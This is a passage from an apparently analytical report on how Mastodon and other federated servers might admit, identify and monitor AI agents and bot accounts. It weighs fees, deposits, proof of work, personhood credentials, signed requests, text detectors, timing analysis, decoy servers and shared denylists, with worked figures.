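| $10 | 43 days | 100% to 333% | 2 days' pay | 40 minutes' pay |
| $100 | 435 days | 1,000% to 3,333% | 20 days' pay | 6 hours 40 minutes' pay |

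If the agent has to pay from its starting balance, a $3 fee would take everything the poorest agents have, and no agent could pay more than $10 until it earned something. The $100 at toot.wales is ten times what the richest new agent has. A person living on $5 a day could perhaps pay $3, so a narrow range of fees would stop agents without savings and still admit some poor people. But even a $1 fee would exclude someone with nothing left after food and rent, while the poorest agent could still pay it.

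The range disappears once an account can earn money. Suppose an agent sells research for $25 and has no other costs. A $3 account is worth buying if it has more than a 12 percent chance of leading to one sale, and a $10 account if the chance is above 40 percent. A $100 account would need to lead to more than four sales. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, bought a piece from an iLands agent out of curiosity, and iLands advertises contracts worth up to $105. But sales seem rare for a population of tens of thousands, and most people who want to talk about gardening or astronomy expect no income from an account, so the whole fee is a loss to them.

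An agent's balance also matters only if nobody else will pay the fee. iLands already covers much of its agents' computing, and an owner who wants an agent on Mastodon might pay $10 without much thought. Even 100 accounts at $10 each would cost a well-funded operator only $1,000. A fee high enough to stop such an operator is far above what many honest newcomers could pay, so poor people would give up first as the price rose.

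Small fees work best against accounts that are each worth very little. If a spammer earns 5 cents from an account before moderators suspend it, even a 10-cent fee makes the account unprofitable. Fees are less effective when moderators act slowly, because an account that survives for six months has much longer to earn back its fee. The website MetaFilter has charged $5 for a new account since 2004, and users have to pay again after every ban.

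A server could reduce the harm to poor newcomers by waiving the fee for anyone a member vouches for. Newcomers who can't afford the fee and have no one to vouch for them would still be left out, unless a moderator had time to read their applications.

### Deposits and computing puzzles

A deposit treats honest and dishonest newcomers differently, because the server returns it to members who behave. Let D be the deposit, p the chance that an abusive member loses it and e the chance that an honest member loses it by mistake. Their expected losses are then

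pD for the abusive member

eD for the honest member

If an abusive member has an 80 percent chance (p) of losing a $10 deposit and an honest member has a 1 percent chance (e), the abusive member expects to lose $8 and the honest one 10 cents. A $10 fee would cost each of them $10. Honest members must still have the $10 up front, so the poorest newcomers gain little from a refund.

A server that takes deposits must also decide who forfeits them. Ethereum can do this automatically because the operators of the computers that confirm its transactions forfeit money for breaches that software can prove, such as signing two conflicting versions of the ledger. Software can't prove in the same way that a joke was cruel or that a film plot needed a content warning, so a moderator would have to judge, and members might reasonably distrust a moderator whose server keeps the forfeited money. If the server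 returns deposits after three months, an agent can also behave until then, collect the money and start posting spam.

Proof of work requires computation from newcomers instead of money. The applicant's device must solve a puzzle that takes many attempts, while the server can check the answer at once. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this in 1992 as a defence against junk email. Newcomers need no payment card or acquaintances, which makes the method attractive for a network such as Nostr, where a relay can require a certain amount of work for each post.

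The weakness of proof of work is that computing is cheap for anyone who buys it in bulk. If one processor core costs 3 cents an hour to rent, a puzzle that keeps it busy for ten minutes costs an attacker half a cent, while someone with an old phone might wait an hour and drain the battery. To cost the attacker the $3 that would empty the poorest iLands agent's balance, the puzzle would have to run for 100 hours. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton similarly found that email puzzles hard enough to discourage spammers would also stop many legitimate senders.

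Easy puzzles can still slow a sudden flood of registrations. At the 2023 peak of 900 registrations a minute, a ten-second puzzle would have kept 150 cores busy. At the same rental price, those cores would cost $4.50 an hour, enough to inconvenience somebody running a script on one computer but not a business. Proof of work also uses computing power without benefiting anybody, whereas a fee can pay for the server. Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers' dues do the least harm when somebody else receives them.

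### What wikis lost by requiring accounts

All these gates are harder for a newcomer to pass than an ordinary sign-up form, and even an ordinary form deters some people. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw measured this effect in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), using 136 wikis that had let anyone edit without an account and then required everyone to log in. Because the change was sudden, they could compare contributions just before and just after it.

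Requiring accounts on the wikis prevented a large share of low-quality contributions. But it also reduced good contributions, including those from people who already had accounts, and only slightly increased the number of new accounts. The great majority of the lost contributions were of higher quality. Apparently, most people who would have fixed a date or a spelling mistake didn't think it was worth registering to do so.

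The loss among existing members is perhaps more surprising, since the only new requirement for them was logging in. Wikis are collaborative, so a drop in contributions from strangers may leave regulars with less to respond to. Moderators can easily count the vandalism that a gate prevents, but they have no record of the corrections that people would otherwise have made.

These wikis chose to require accounts, and some may have done so because vandalism was already rising, which could affect the comparison. The study also predates agents, and the value of a gate depends heavily on the mix of good and bad contributions. Suppose a gate stops 30 percent of good contributions and 60 percent of bad ones. If 90 good and 10 bad contributions arrive in a week, the wiki loses 27 good ones to avoid 6 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if each bad one does a lot of harm. If 1,000 bad contributions arrive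 with the same 90 good ones, it loses 27 to avoid 600. Restricting admission could therefore be the right choice in 2026 even for a community that was right to stay open in 2010.

But that calculation assumes that the gate stops agents at least as well as it stopped vandals. Requiring an account deterred people because registering is tedious, which doesn't deter a program. If the gate stops 30 percent of people's good contributions and only 1 percent of agents' bad ones, the same wiki loses 27 good contributions to block 10 bad ones, and another 990 bad ones still get through. Long forms and waiting periods are especially prone to this problem because they favor whoever is most patient. Money and personal relationships are harder for an agent to supply, but they are also unevenly distributed among people.

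### The server next door

Restricting sign-up on one Mastodon server protects its members only from accounts on that server. An agent that fails to get into toot.wales can register on a server with open sign-up and still send posts to people on toot.wales through federation. Each administrator who leaves sign-up open therefore creates work for others. On October 29, the moderator of wandering.shop, which had long moderated its sign-ups and enforced basic rules, appealed to other moderators to do the same (proprietor, 2026).

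Attackers can also move between networks. Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored operation, creates accounts that spread thousands of copies of pro-Russian posts to try to influence language models. After more than a year on ActivityPub, the protocol that Mastodon uses, it shifted its account creation to servers on Bluesky's AT Protocol in November 2026. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) notes that the operation was registering on possibly unmonitored servers with open sign-up. Stricter sign-up on Mastodon may have encouraged the move, but IFTAS gives no reason for it.

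Others avoid sign-up by taking over existing accounts. In October 2026, automated spam spread across Mastodon from hijacked accounts, with each post mentioning 30 to 40 people. IFTAS's *“share.google” Spam* (2026) quotes one administrator who had suspended hundreds of compromised accounts in 48 hours, only two of them on his own server. He thought the attacker was using stolen passwords. The accounts' original owners were real people who would have passed any of these admission checks.

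## Admission by proof of personhood or of an accountable owner

Hijacked accounts show why an administrator who asks for proof of identity has to be clear about what the proof establishes. A credential can be evidence that its holder is human, that the network counts the holder only once, or that someone will answer for what the account does. Administrators can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of all three.

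### Human, unique and accountable

Being human, being counted only once and being accountable are separate properties. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, was for years fair evidence that an applicant was human, but one person could solve a hundred of them and open a hundred accounts. A trade association that gives each registered company one vote counts every member once, though none of its members is human. An airline that takes responsibility for thirty AI customer-service agents is accountable for all of them, but they are neither human nor thirty separate parties. A voter in a secret ballot is human and votes once, but nobody can find out who wrote an insult on a ballot paper.

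A valid login is weak evidence of who or what is using it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a program can use a person's account credentials, and that an ordinary script with no language model can use an AI agent's credentials.

The evidence a server needs depends on the problem. To stop one operator from swinging a poll, the server has to count each participant once. A member defamed by an agent wants someone to be held responsible, and a support group for bereaved parents may want to talk only with humans.

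### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing which one. The term comes from *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and many other institutions. The paper draws on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s, and on "proof of personhood" systems from blockchain communities. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credential to link the holder's accounts on different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. The issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, is the kind of authority that Douceur's result requires.

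The issuer first has to establish that an applicant is a real person and has not applied before. It can check a document that is hard to get twice, such as a passport. It can measure part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the result with those of earlier applicants. Or it can have existing credential holders vouch for newcomers, although someone with several separate circles of friends might get several credentials this way.

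The applicant's phone then generates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys, and the secret key stays on the phone. An issuer that checks passports can record each applicant's passport number without recording which key is theirs. It can then refuse a second application with the same passport without knowing whose key is whose, as long as it doesn't keep other details, such as the time of application, that would link passport numbers to keys.

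To join a service, the holder uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The holder proves that they have a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list, and the service can check this without learning which public key it matches.

That would still let the holder join twice, so the phone also computes a nullifier, a number that depends on the secret key and the service. In simplified form,

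nullifier = H(secret key, service name)

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A holder always has the same nullifier at the same service, which can therefore recognise a second application. At any other service the nullifier is different, and nobody without the secret key can tell that the two belong together. Friedman and Resnick's intermediary certified one pseudonym for one community, whereas a single visit to this issuer is enough for all of them.

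A service may also allow more than one account per holder. Adler and colleagues give the example of three, with no visible link between them. But if even the service can't link the accounts, banning one leaves the holder with the other two.

Credentials need to expire or require regular checks, to limit theft and resale. But if each renewal comes with a new secret key, all the holder's nullifiers change, and someone a server banned for life can rejoin after the next renewal. An issuer could require holders to keep the same key, but some will lose the phones that hold their keys. An issuer with no record of which key belongs to whom can't cancel the old key when it issues a new one.

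### One credential, a thousand servers

Adler and colleagues give examples of single platforms. On Mastodon, each server could count as a separate service. A person with one credential could then open an account on each of a thousand servers, and the nullifiers would not show that the accounts were related.

The servers could instead agree to use one service name for the whole network, so that each person had the same nullifier everywhere. They could then compare lists to limit each person to one account. But like any single pseudonym, the shared nullifier would also link a person's accounts on different servers, so it is hard to combine unlinkable accounts with a network-wide limit. The method would also work only among servers that required credentials and reported their lists honestly, and anyone can set up a server that does neither.

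### Pseudonym parties

In 2008, computer scientist Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed a way to count people without documents or biometrics. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) develops the idea, which Ford calls a pseudonym party. It relies on each person having only one body, which can be in only one place at a time.

Each person who attends a party displays a code on a phone and gets one anonymous token for it, valid until the next party. At a party of a few dozen people, an organiser scans the codes and sends everyone the list. The attendees count the people in the room and sign the list if the numbers match. When hundreds attend, they gather in a closed area, and the organiser shuts the entrances at a fixed time. The organiser then scans one code from each person as they leave one by one, and anyone may film. Larger groups can hold parties in several places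 at the same time so that nobody can attend two.

Ford objects that government documents exclude stateless people and many refugees. He says biometric systems have serious privacy and security problems and still exclude some people. He also thinks that vouching networks either intrude on privacy or don't work, and that they can't stop someone from slowly collecting identities from separate groups of acquaintances.

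An agent cannot attend a pseudonym party, but its operator can pay people to attend. At $20 per person, a thousand tokens a month would cost $240,000 a year, which would deter most spammers but perhaps not a government. Ford also worries that people will sell their tokens or hand them over under threat, and suggests giving each attendee a moment of enforced privacy, as in a polling booth.

Attendance is also a burden on honest members, who must turn up repeatedly. Members of a server for data scientists may live in forty countries, and some people are too ill to travel. Since each new token is anonymous, a banned member can come back after the next party. Short intervals between parties make tokens less useful to buyers, but they also let banned members return sooner.

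### World ID and its rivals

The largest personhood system in Adler and colleagues' survey was Worldcoin, now called World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. It had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, whereas a rival, Proof of Humanity, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether these systems meet the paper's two requirements. Sam Altman co-founded the company that led World ID's early development and was also chief executive of OpenAI, where three of the paper's authors worked. Adler and colleagues state that they do not endorse World ID or any other system.

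In October 2026, World launched tools for banks that combine live-person checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Knudsen reports in *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske* (2026) that the video-call company Zoom was also introducing World ID. The month before the bank launch, World had released open-source software for zero-knowledge proofs on phones. McConvey mentions age checks as one use in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (2026).

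Banks generally have to know their customers' legal names already, so they probably worry most about fabricated faces on video calls. Mastodon server administrators, by contrast, need to know whether two applicants are the same person, but they don't need names.

Some of World's rivals focus on showing that a person approved what an agent is doing. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents in October, while Proof worked on signed authorisation. *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a test in which agents present an identity credential when they propose a payment. These methods help to establish who is accountable, but a fingerprint approving one agent's purchase doesn't show whether the same person runs many other agents.

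### The arguments over personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues argue for personhood credentials on the grounds that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break the best cryptography. A server that relied on these credentials would not have to guess whether a language model had written an application. It would also learn less about its members than if it asked for a phone number or a photograph of a passport, and a banned member could not simply register again right away.

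But a person can pass the check and then hand the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service doesn't limit the number of accounts per credential. People would verify one account after another and pass them on, much as they now solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent. Adler and colleagues argue that a limit forces the farm to find a new person for every account or two, and that a scammer with one profile does less harm than one with hundreds.

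The strength of this reply depends on how much people would charge to rent out their credentials. At $5 each, a thousand accounts would cost $5,000, compared with $85 at the lowest of the older prices for phone-verified Google accounts. But somebody who has never heard of Mastodon gives up nothing by renting out a place there, so the price could be much lower. The same person could also rent out a place on every other server, and unlinkability would keep anyone from noticing. Frequent checks that the original owner still holds the credential would make renting harder, but they would also be a regular chore for everyone else.

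Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for itself. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and a choice of several issuers. But with more issuers, each person can have more accounts. A server that accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential limits each person to five accounts. If one issuer starts selling credentials, the limit no longer applies to anyone willing to buy them. The count at Ford's parties is easier to check, because people in the room can compare the list with the number of people present, whereas nobody outside a passport office can check its count.

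Servers would also gain power, because people they banned could no longer return under a new name. That is useful against spammers but harsh on a member who misunderstood a rule.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Biometrics would reach more people, though some systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. A server could also make credentials optional, but if most members displayed one, readers might start to distrust those who didn't, a risk Adler and colleagues acknowledge.

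### Credentials for agents

In Adler and colleagues' proposal, a person can also use a personhood credential to vouch for their agents under a pseudonym. A service could then see that ten agents had the same owner and, if one of them did harm, suspend that owner from running agents. Adler and colleagues argue that this could work even if it were voluntary, because trustworthy owners would want to verify their agents, which would make unverified ones look suspicious. Their argument assumes that honest owners can easily get a credential and have no other reason to avoid it.

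The owner would still be unnamed, and a person whom an agent has harmed can't sue a pseudonym, so some administrators, like the one at toot.wales, demand a name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "traceable identity", which would show which agent did what, for whom and with whose permission. Each agent would have a unique identifier and credentials, limited in scope and time, that it can't pass to another agent. Operators would also have to renew these credentials when they changed an agent's model, which would give servers some warning of the switch.

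Existing systems fall well short of this. Agents that use Google's Agent2Agent protocol describe themselves on "agent cards", but the protocol doesn't check that the cards are true. *AIP* (2026) lists seven properties that an identity system for agents needs and finds that no existing system has more than four. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that companies increasingly issue identifiers for agents, but each in its own format. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI were final, although developers already use some of the drafts.

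Much of the practical work concerns payments, presumably because a merchant loses money if a customer later denies having authorised a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties the user's signed permission to the contents of a particular transaction. A post has no buyer or seller, and there is no obvious moment at which an owner would approve it.

### Signed requests and open registries

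Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise a bot whose operator wants to identify it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own site. Whenever the bot requests a page from another site, it signs the request with the secret key and includes the public key's location. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which an impostor using the bot's name can't produce.

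The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has taken up the method. In September, Meunier and Major (2026) set out a working-group draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which was not yet a standard. Vercel, Shopify and Visa had already adopted Web Bot Auth by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

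A signature often identifies only the company that supplies an agent. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that people other than the owner now direct many bots. Cloudflare notes that the signing method for agents on AgentCore, an Amazon service, does not identify individual users. If one of a supplier's 10,000 customers uses an agent to harass people, a server can block all 10,000 or ask the supplier for help.

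Websites also need to find out which keys belong to whom. In October 2025, Cloudflare offered an open registry format for this. A registry lists web addresses where agents' keys can be found, and anyone can write one or import someone else's. For example, a group of Mastodon administrators could keep a shared list of agents whose operators answer complaints.

Two months earlier, Nemethi (2025) had objected in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* that Cloudflare's version let the company decide which bots could be trusted, which suited its business better than an open web. Open registries partly meet this objection, and a website can check signatures without Cloudflare. But volunteers with little time will probably import the most popular list, which will give its maintainer a large say in which agents get in.

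Signing is voluntary, so operators who want their agents to pass as people will leave the requests unsigned. Operators can also create as many keys as they like, so a server can use a signature to recognise a bot it has dealt with before, but not to count operators.

### What the work on agent identity proves

The most formal of the 2026 proposals comes from Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. They register each agent on a blockchain together with a fingerprint of its model, a record of its usual behaviour, its public key and its owner's identifier. They then prove three things:

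- Someone without an agent's secret key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent, provided that nobody can forge signatures and no two agents share an identifier.
- An agent's wallet carries out an action only if the registered owner has permitted it, the permission is still in force and the owner has not revoked it. This holds as long as fewer than a third of the computers that maintain the ledger are faulty.
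- The system detects a swapped model if the swap changes the agent's measured behaviour by more than a set amount.

The result on swapped models nearly assumes its conclusion, but it shows the limit of detection. In the paper's example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and an alert is raised if this changes by more than 45 milliseconds. The system would detect a swap that slows the agent to 280 milliseconds but miss one that slows it to 230.

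Ramil and colleagues call the impersonation result "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but acknowledge that it doesn't cover an operator who creates large numbers of valid identities. They leave that problem to registration fees. Such fees did not prevent mass registrations under ERC-8004.

They also distinguish between attributing harm and making someone pay for it. Their system can link an agent to its owner's identifier, but it can't collect compensation beyond the money the owner set aside in advance. The owner may also be pseudonymous, in which case the proof leads to a cryptographic key and somebody still has to find out whose it is.

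Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, propose a legal and institutional design that gives agents identities their owners can't transfer, so that each agent's liabilities stay attached to it. They compare agents to ships, which maritime law can hold liable even when nobody can find the owner. The analogy is imperfect because a court that seizes a ship takes something valuable from its owner, while the operator of an agent can keep a copy of the program and register it again. A ban on transfers would stop operators from selling an identity with a good record, but not from abandoning one with a bad record.

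### An honest person with fifty agents

Suppose a bus enthusiast runs fifty declared agents on a Mastodon server, each posting about delays in a different town. The server is about to vote on its rules, and each eligible account gets one vote. The table shows what she would get under each scheme.

| Scheme | Accounts for her agents | Her votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that only people may join | None | One |
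| Personhood credential, one account per holder | None, unless she gives up her own | One |
| Personhood credential, three unlinked accounts per holder | Two, besides her own | Three |
| Personhood credential, with agents registered under it | Fifty | One |
| Named operator | Fifty | One, if the server checks names against documents |
| Signed requests from an agent supplier | Fifty | None, because the server can't tell the supplier's customers apart |
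| Blockchain registry | Fifty, for fifty fees | Fifty, if each identity has a vote |

Letting her keep all fifty accounts but giving her only one vote seems the fairest result. Readers in each town get a useful service, and she has no more say over the rules than anyone else. A limit of one account per person would shut out the bus reports to prevent an abuse she never intended.

Registering agents under a personhood credential gives this result without revealing the owner's name. If only accounts with a credential can vote, it also removes one reason to hide agents, because an undeclared agent gives its owner no extra votes. Fifty undeclared agents could still fill the discussion before the vote with replies that seem to come from fifty people.

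The scheme does not fit organisations. If the bus company ran the same fifty agents, it would have no iris to scan and could only send an employee to a pseudonym party, who would then be lending the company a personal credential. It would be better for the server to admit the company as a named operator with fifty accounts and no vote.

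## Monitoring and its cost

If the bus enthusiast registers her fifty agents under one credential, the server can limit her to one vote. Somebody still has to notice if one of the agents starts posting advertisements, or if another member has brought in fifty undeclared agents. Ostrom found that monitoring lasted where it took little effort, often because people did it while using the resource, and where the monitors answered to the other users. Neither condition is guaranteed on a network where an agent can write a post in seconds and a person needs minutes to check it.

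### Watching as a by-product

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom describes irrigation systems in which farmers take water in turns. A farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, but the next farmer is already waiting at the ditch and would notice. Neither of them has to make a special trip to guard the water.

Some monitoring on a social network takes just as little effort. Members read posts anyway, so they notice an insult or an unmarked film spoiler and can report it with a click. But they are unlikely to notice that a friendly newcomer is one of forty accounts run by the same operator, because each member sees only a few posts from a few of those accounts.

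An agent that posts every ten seconds writes 360 posts an hour. If each takes three minutes to check, it would take 18 moderators to keep up. Fortunately, they don't have to read everything. If one post in ten breaks a rule, a moderator who checks 20 of the agent's posts at random will find at least one breach with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A moderator can therefore usually catch the account in an hour, however much it posts. But if the same 360 posts come from 360 accounts, 36 accounts have broken a rule, and the moderator will find about two of them in an hour. The number of accounts matters more than the number of posts, so monitoring takes much more of a moderator's time when identities are free.

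### Labels and text detectors

The method that takes the least work is to let operators declare their agents. Mastodon has a setting that labels an account as automated on its profile. People have little reason to apply the label falsely, so a labeled account is almost certainly automated. A missing label is much weaker evidence that an account is not automated, because labels, like signed requests, are voluntary. Labels still save moderators some work by letting them focus on unlabeled accounts.

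Detectors of machine-written text look for undeclared use of language models. A detector scores each passage, and its operator sets the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but flags more people by mistake.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61 percent of non-native speakers' English exam essays as AI-generated. Some newer detectors are far more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram, a commercial detector, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. But those results apply only to the AI models they tested, and newer models may write differently.

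*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, used the AI-text detector Pangram to check its participants' work. Wiki Education received 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025. Only 314 concerned live articles, and most of the rest came from practice pages. The alerts let staff talk to participants early, which was easy because staff already knew who the participants were. The number of alerts doesn't show how many were wrong or how much machine-written text the detector missed.

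Even a perfect detector of AI-written text can't show a server's administrators who is running an account. It would flag a person who asked a language model to correct their grammar, and it would have no text to examine from an account that never posts.

### When most applicants are agents

A detector's error rate can give a misleading idea of how well it will protect a server. Suppose 100 people and 900 agents sign up, and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of each group. It mistakes 5 people for agents and 45 agents for people. The server then admits 95 people and 45 agents, so about a third of its new members are agents.

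With h people, a agents and an error rate of e each way, the agents' share of those admitted is

ae / (ae + h(1 − e))

The next table applies the same detector to different mixes of applicants.

| People among 1,000 sign-ups | People admitted | Agents admitted | Agents' share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

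A detector that works well in an ordinary month can fail during a wave of automated sign-ups, even if it remains just as accurate. If 900 agents and 100 people apply, the detector can miss at most 5 of the agents, or about 0.6 percent, to keep agents to 5 percent of new members.

Agents can also apply again. If the 855 that the server refused return under new names and the detector evaluates each one from scratch, the server will admit about 43 more. Agents then make up 88 of 183 new members, or 48 percent, and the five people the server turned away may never reapply.

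A second detector with the same error rate would cut the original 45 agents to about 2 and wrongly refuse another 5 people, if its errors were unrelated to the first detector's. Two programs that read the same application text will probably miss many of the same agents. A check on something else, such as how the account behaves after joining, is more likely to catch agents the first detector missed.

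### What posting times reveal

On Moltbook, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents ran by themselves and which had people directing them. An agent left to its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who keeps telling it to post would disturb the rhythm. Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

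An account with gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.16. An account with four half-hour gaps and an 18-hour gap has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.75. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-driven. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-driven and 29.9 percent fell in between.

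Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the error rate of these results can't be calculated. The main check came from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as a sign that people had brought their agents back first. But 36.9 percent is close to the overall share in the first version of Li's study, which used fewer days of data. The revised overall share is 54.8 percent, so the difference is probably smaller than it looks.

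The outage could also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent posted every four hours except for one 44-hour gap when the site was down. With nine ordinary gaps and one long one, its CoV would be 1.5, which counts as human-driven. The first version's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing such gaps. The switch to more frequent visits on February 5 might also have made an agent that followed its instructions look irregular.

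Other evidence from Moltbook suggests that irregular timing is a poor sign of human direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly, even though their activity looked automated. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days and posted 48 percent of them less than five seconds after the previous one, too fast for a person to have typed them. Moltbook still briefly suspended the agent for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets that uses Li's measure, treats regular timing more cautiously, as evidence only of "automation-consistent behavior".

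A Mastodon administrator also could not screen new applicants by the timing of their posts, because they have none yet. Even on Moltbook, Li could classify only 9,838 accounts, about 18 percent of the agents in the data.

Comparing the timing of different accounts may be more useful. Li found four accounts that together wrote 32 percent of all comments, often on the same posts within seconds of each other. This strongly suggests a single operator but doesn't identify them. After Moltbook intervened, the four accounts' share of activity fell to 0.5 percent.

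### A server left open on purpose

Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes a server that the Dutch group set up on Bluesky's AT Protocol, with open sign-up, to see who would register. In two months, the group caught 223 fake accounts. The weekly count rose from about seven in early September to 53 in November.

None of the 223 accounts posted anything, so a text detector would have missed them all. They followed an average of about 36 accounts each, and many followed the same ones, including an imitation of an American political commentator and a supposed expert in recovering hacked accounts. A few thousand followers would make accounts like these look more credible. Post-X Society doesn't establish whether the people running the followed accounts had paid for the followers.

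A decoy server works well because it has no community to attract honest newcomers. Almost every account that registers is therefore suspicious, so even a crude test will rarely flag an innocent person. The server's owner can also see everything the accounts do there.

Bluesky had already banned 167 of the 223 accounts, so the decoy exposed at most 56 that the company hadn't yet dealt with. It also caught only operators who look for unguarded servers, so the count doesn't show how many fake accounts exist elsewhere. A simple script could have run all the accounts without a language model. While the decoy was running, the accounts also inflated scammers' popularity on the real network, which is a good reason not to run one indefinitely.

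### Automated moderators

Agents can write posts in seconds that take people minutes to check, and software that reads every post could remove much of that gap. ClueBot NG has done something similar on Wikipedia for years. Its developers report that it catches about 40 percent of vandalism if they accept wrongly reversing one in 1,000 good edits, and about 55 percent if they accept one in 400. A moderator built on a language model can also read a server's rules and judge whether a post gives away a film's ending, which older filters could not do reliably.

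Human moderators still have to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose members of a server write 20,000 acceptable posts a day and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If every author appeals and each appeal takes two minutes to settle, the moderators need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day to handle the appeals. Lowering the error rate to 0.1 percent reduces this to 40 minutes, but the software will probably miss more breaches. Agents can appeal as easily as they post, as the administrator of toot.wales discovered.

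Ostrom's second condition also becomes harder to meet. Members can ask a moderator to explain a decision and complain if the answer is poor, but a moderator who approves every flag without reading the post cannot explain the decision. A server also cannot expect its agents to volunteer as monitors, since agents on Moltbook rarely downvoted each other.

### Watching across servers

Some abuse is visible only across many servers. On December 5, 2026, IFTAS published an alert on Portal Kombat, a pro-Russian operation that had begun creating accounts on AT Protocol servers. The operation opens only a handful of accounts a day on any one server, too few to trigger sign-up rate limits. If it opened four a day on each of 50 servers, each administrator would see four slightly odd newcomers a day, while someone with reports from all 50 would see 200 similar accounts.

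IFTAS keeps a public list of servers where it has found suspected Portal Kombat accounts, with examples of their usernames and profile texts. Administrators can look up their own server and compare its accounts with the examples. IFTAS was also trying to contact the servers' operators, and it advised operators who weren't monitoring their servers to require invitations or close sign-up. It had not yet automated its tracking of these accounts for the AT Protocol.

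IFTAS also publishes denylists, shared lists that administrators can use to decide what to block. One covers abandoned servers that nobody moderates, and IFTAS may extend it to AT Protocol servers. Sharing this work saves time. If 1,000 administrators each took ten minutes to investigate the same server, they would need about 167 hours in total. IFTAS could investigate it much more thoroughly in two hours and give everyone the result.

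The arrangement also makes many servers depend on IFTAS, one small organisation that relies on volunteers, grants and donations. Administrators had used the web service of its CARIAD Domain Observatory for moderation data based on a consensus among servers. In July 2026, IFTAS announced that it was shutting down the service and moving to a replacement. A commercial supplier might also shut down and replace a service, but volunteer moderators have less capacity to adapt.

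### Who checks the list-makers

IFTAS describes its role as "to support, not control". Administrators choose whether to use its lists and can stop at any time, so IFTAS has good reason to keep their trust. It has much less reason to worry about the members of a server that it lists by mistake. Those members may lose contact with friends on hundreds of other servers because of a list they had no say in and may not know exists. In Ostrom's terms, the monitors answer to only some of the people they affect.

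A list-maker can reduce this risk by publishing its reasons and evidence for each entry, setting a review date and giving listed servers a way to appeal. But openness also helps the people the list-maker is trying to catch. IFTAS doesn't publish all the signs it uses to identify Portal Kombat accounts, although operators can ask for more details privately. That seems sensible, but someone whose account matches an unpublished sign can't dispute it.

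One compromise would be to let an outside reviewer see the evidence in confidence and check a random sample of entries. If the reviewer found no mistakes in 50 entries, the list's error rate would probably be below 6 percent, because a list with a 6 percent error rate would pass that check only about 5 percent of the time. But on a list of 2,000 servers, even a 5 percent error rate would mean 100 wrong entries, so the review couldn't replace appeals.

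Lists based on agreement between servers have a different weakness. Suppose a list includes any server that at least five of ten trusted administrators have blocked. If one administrator blocks a server by mistake and four others copy the block without investigating, the server is listed on one person's judgment. To prevent this, the list's maintainers would need to know which blocks came from independent investigations, and many administrators probably don't record that.

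### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

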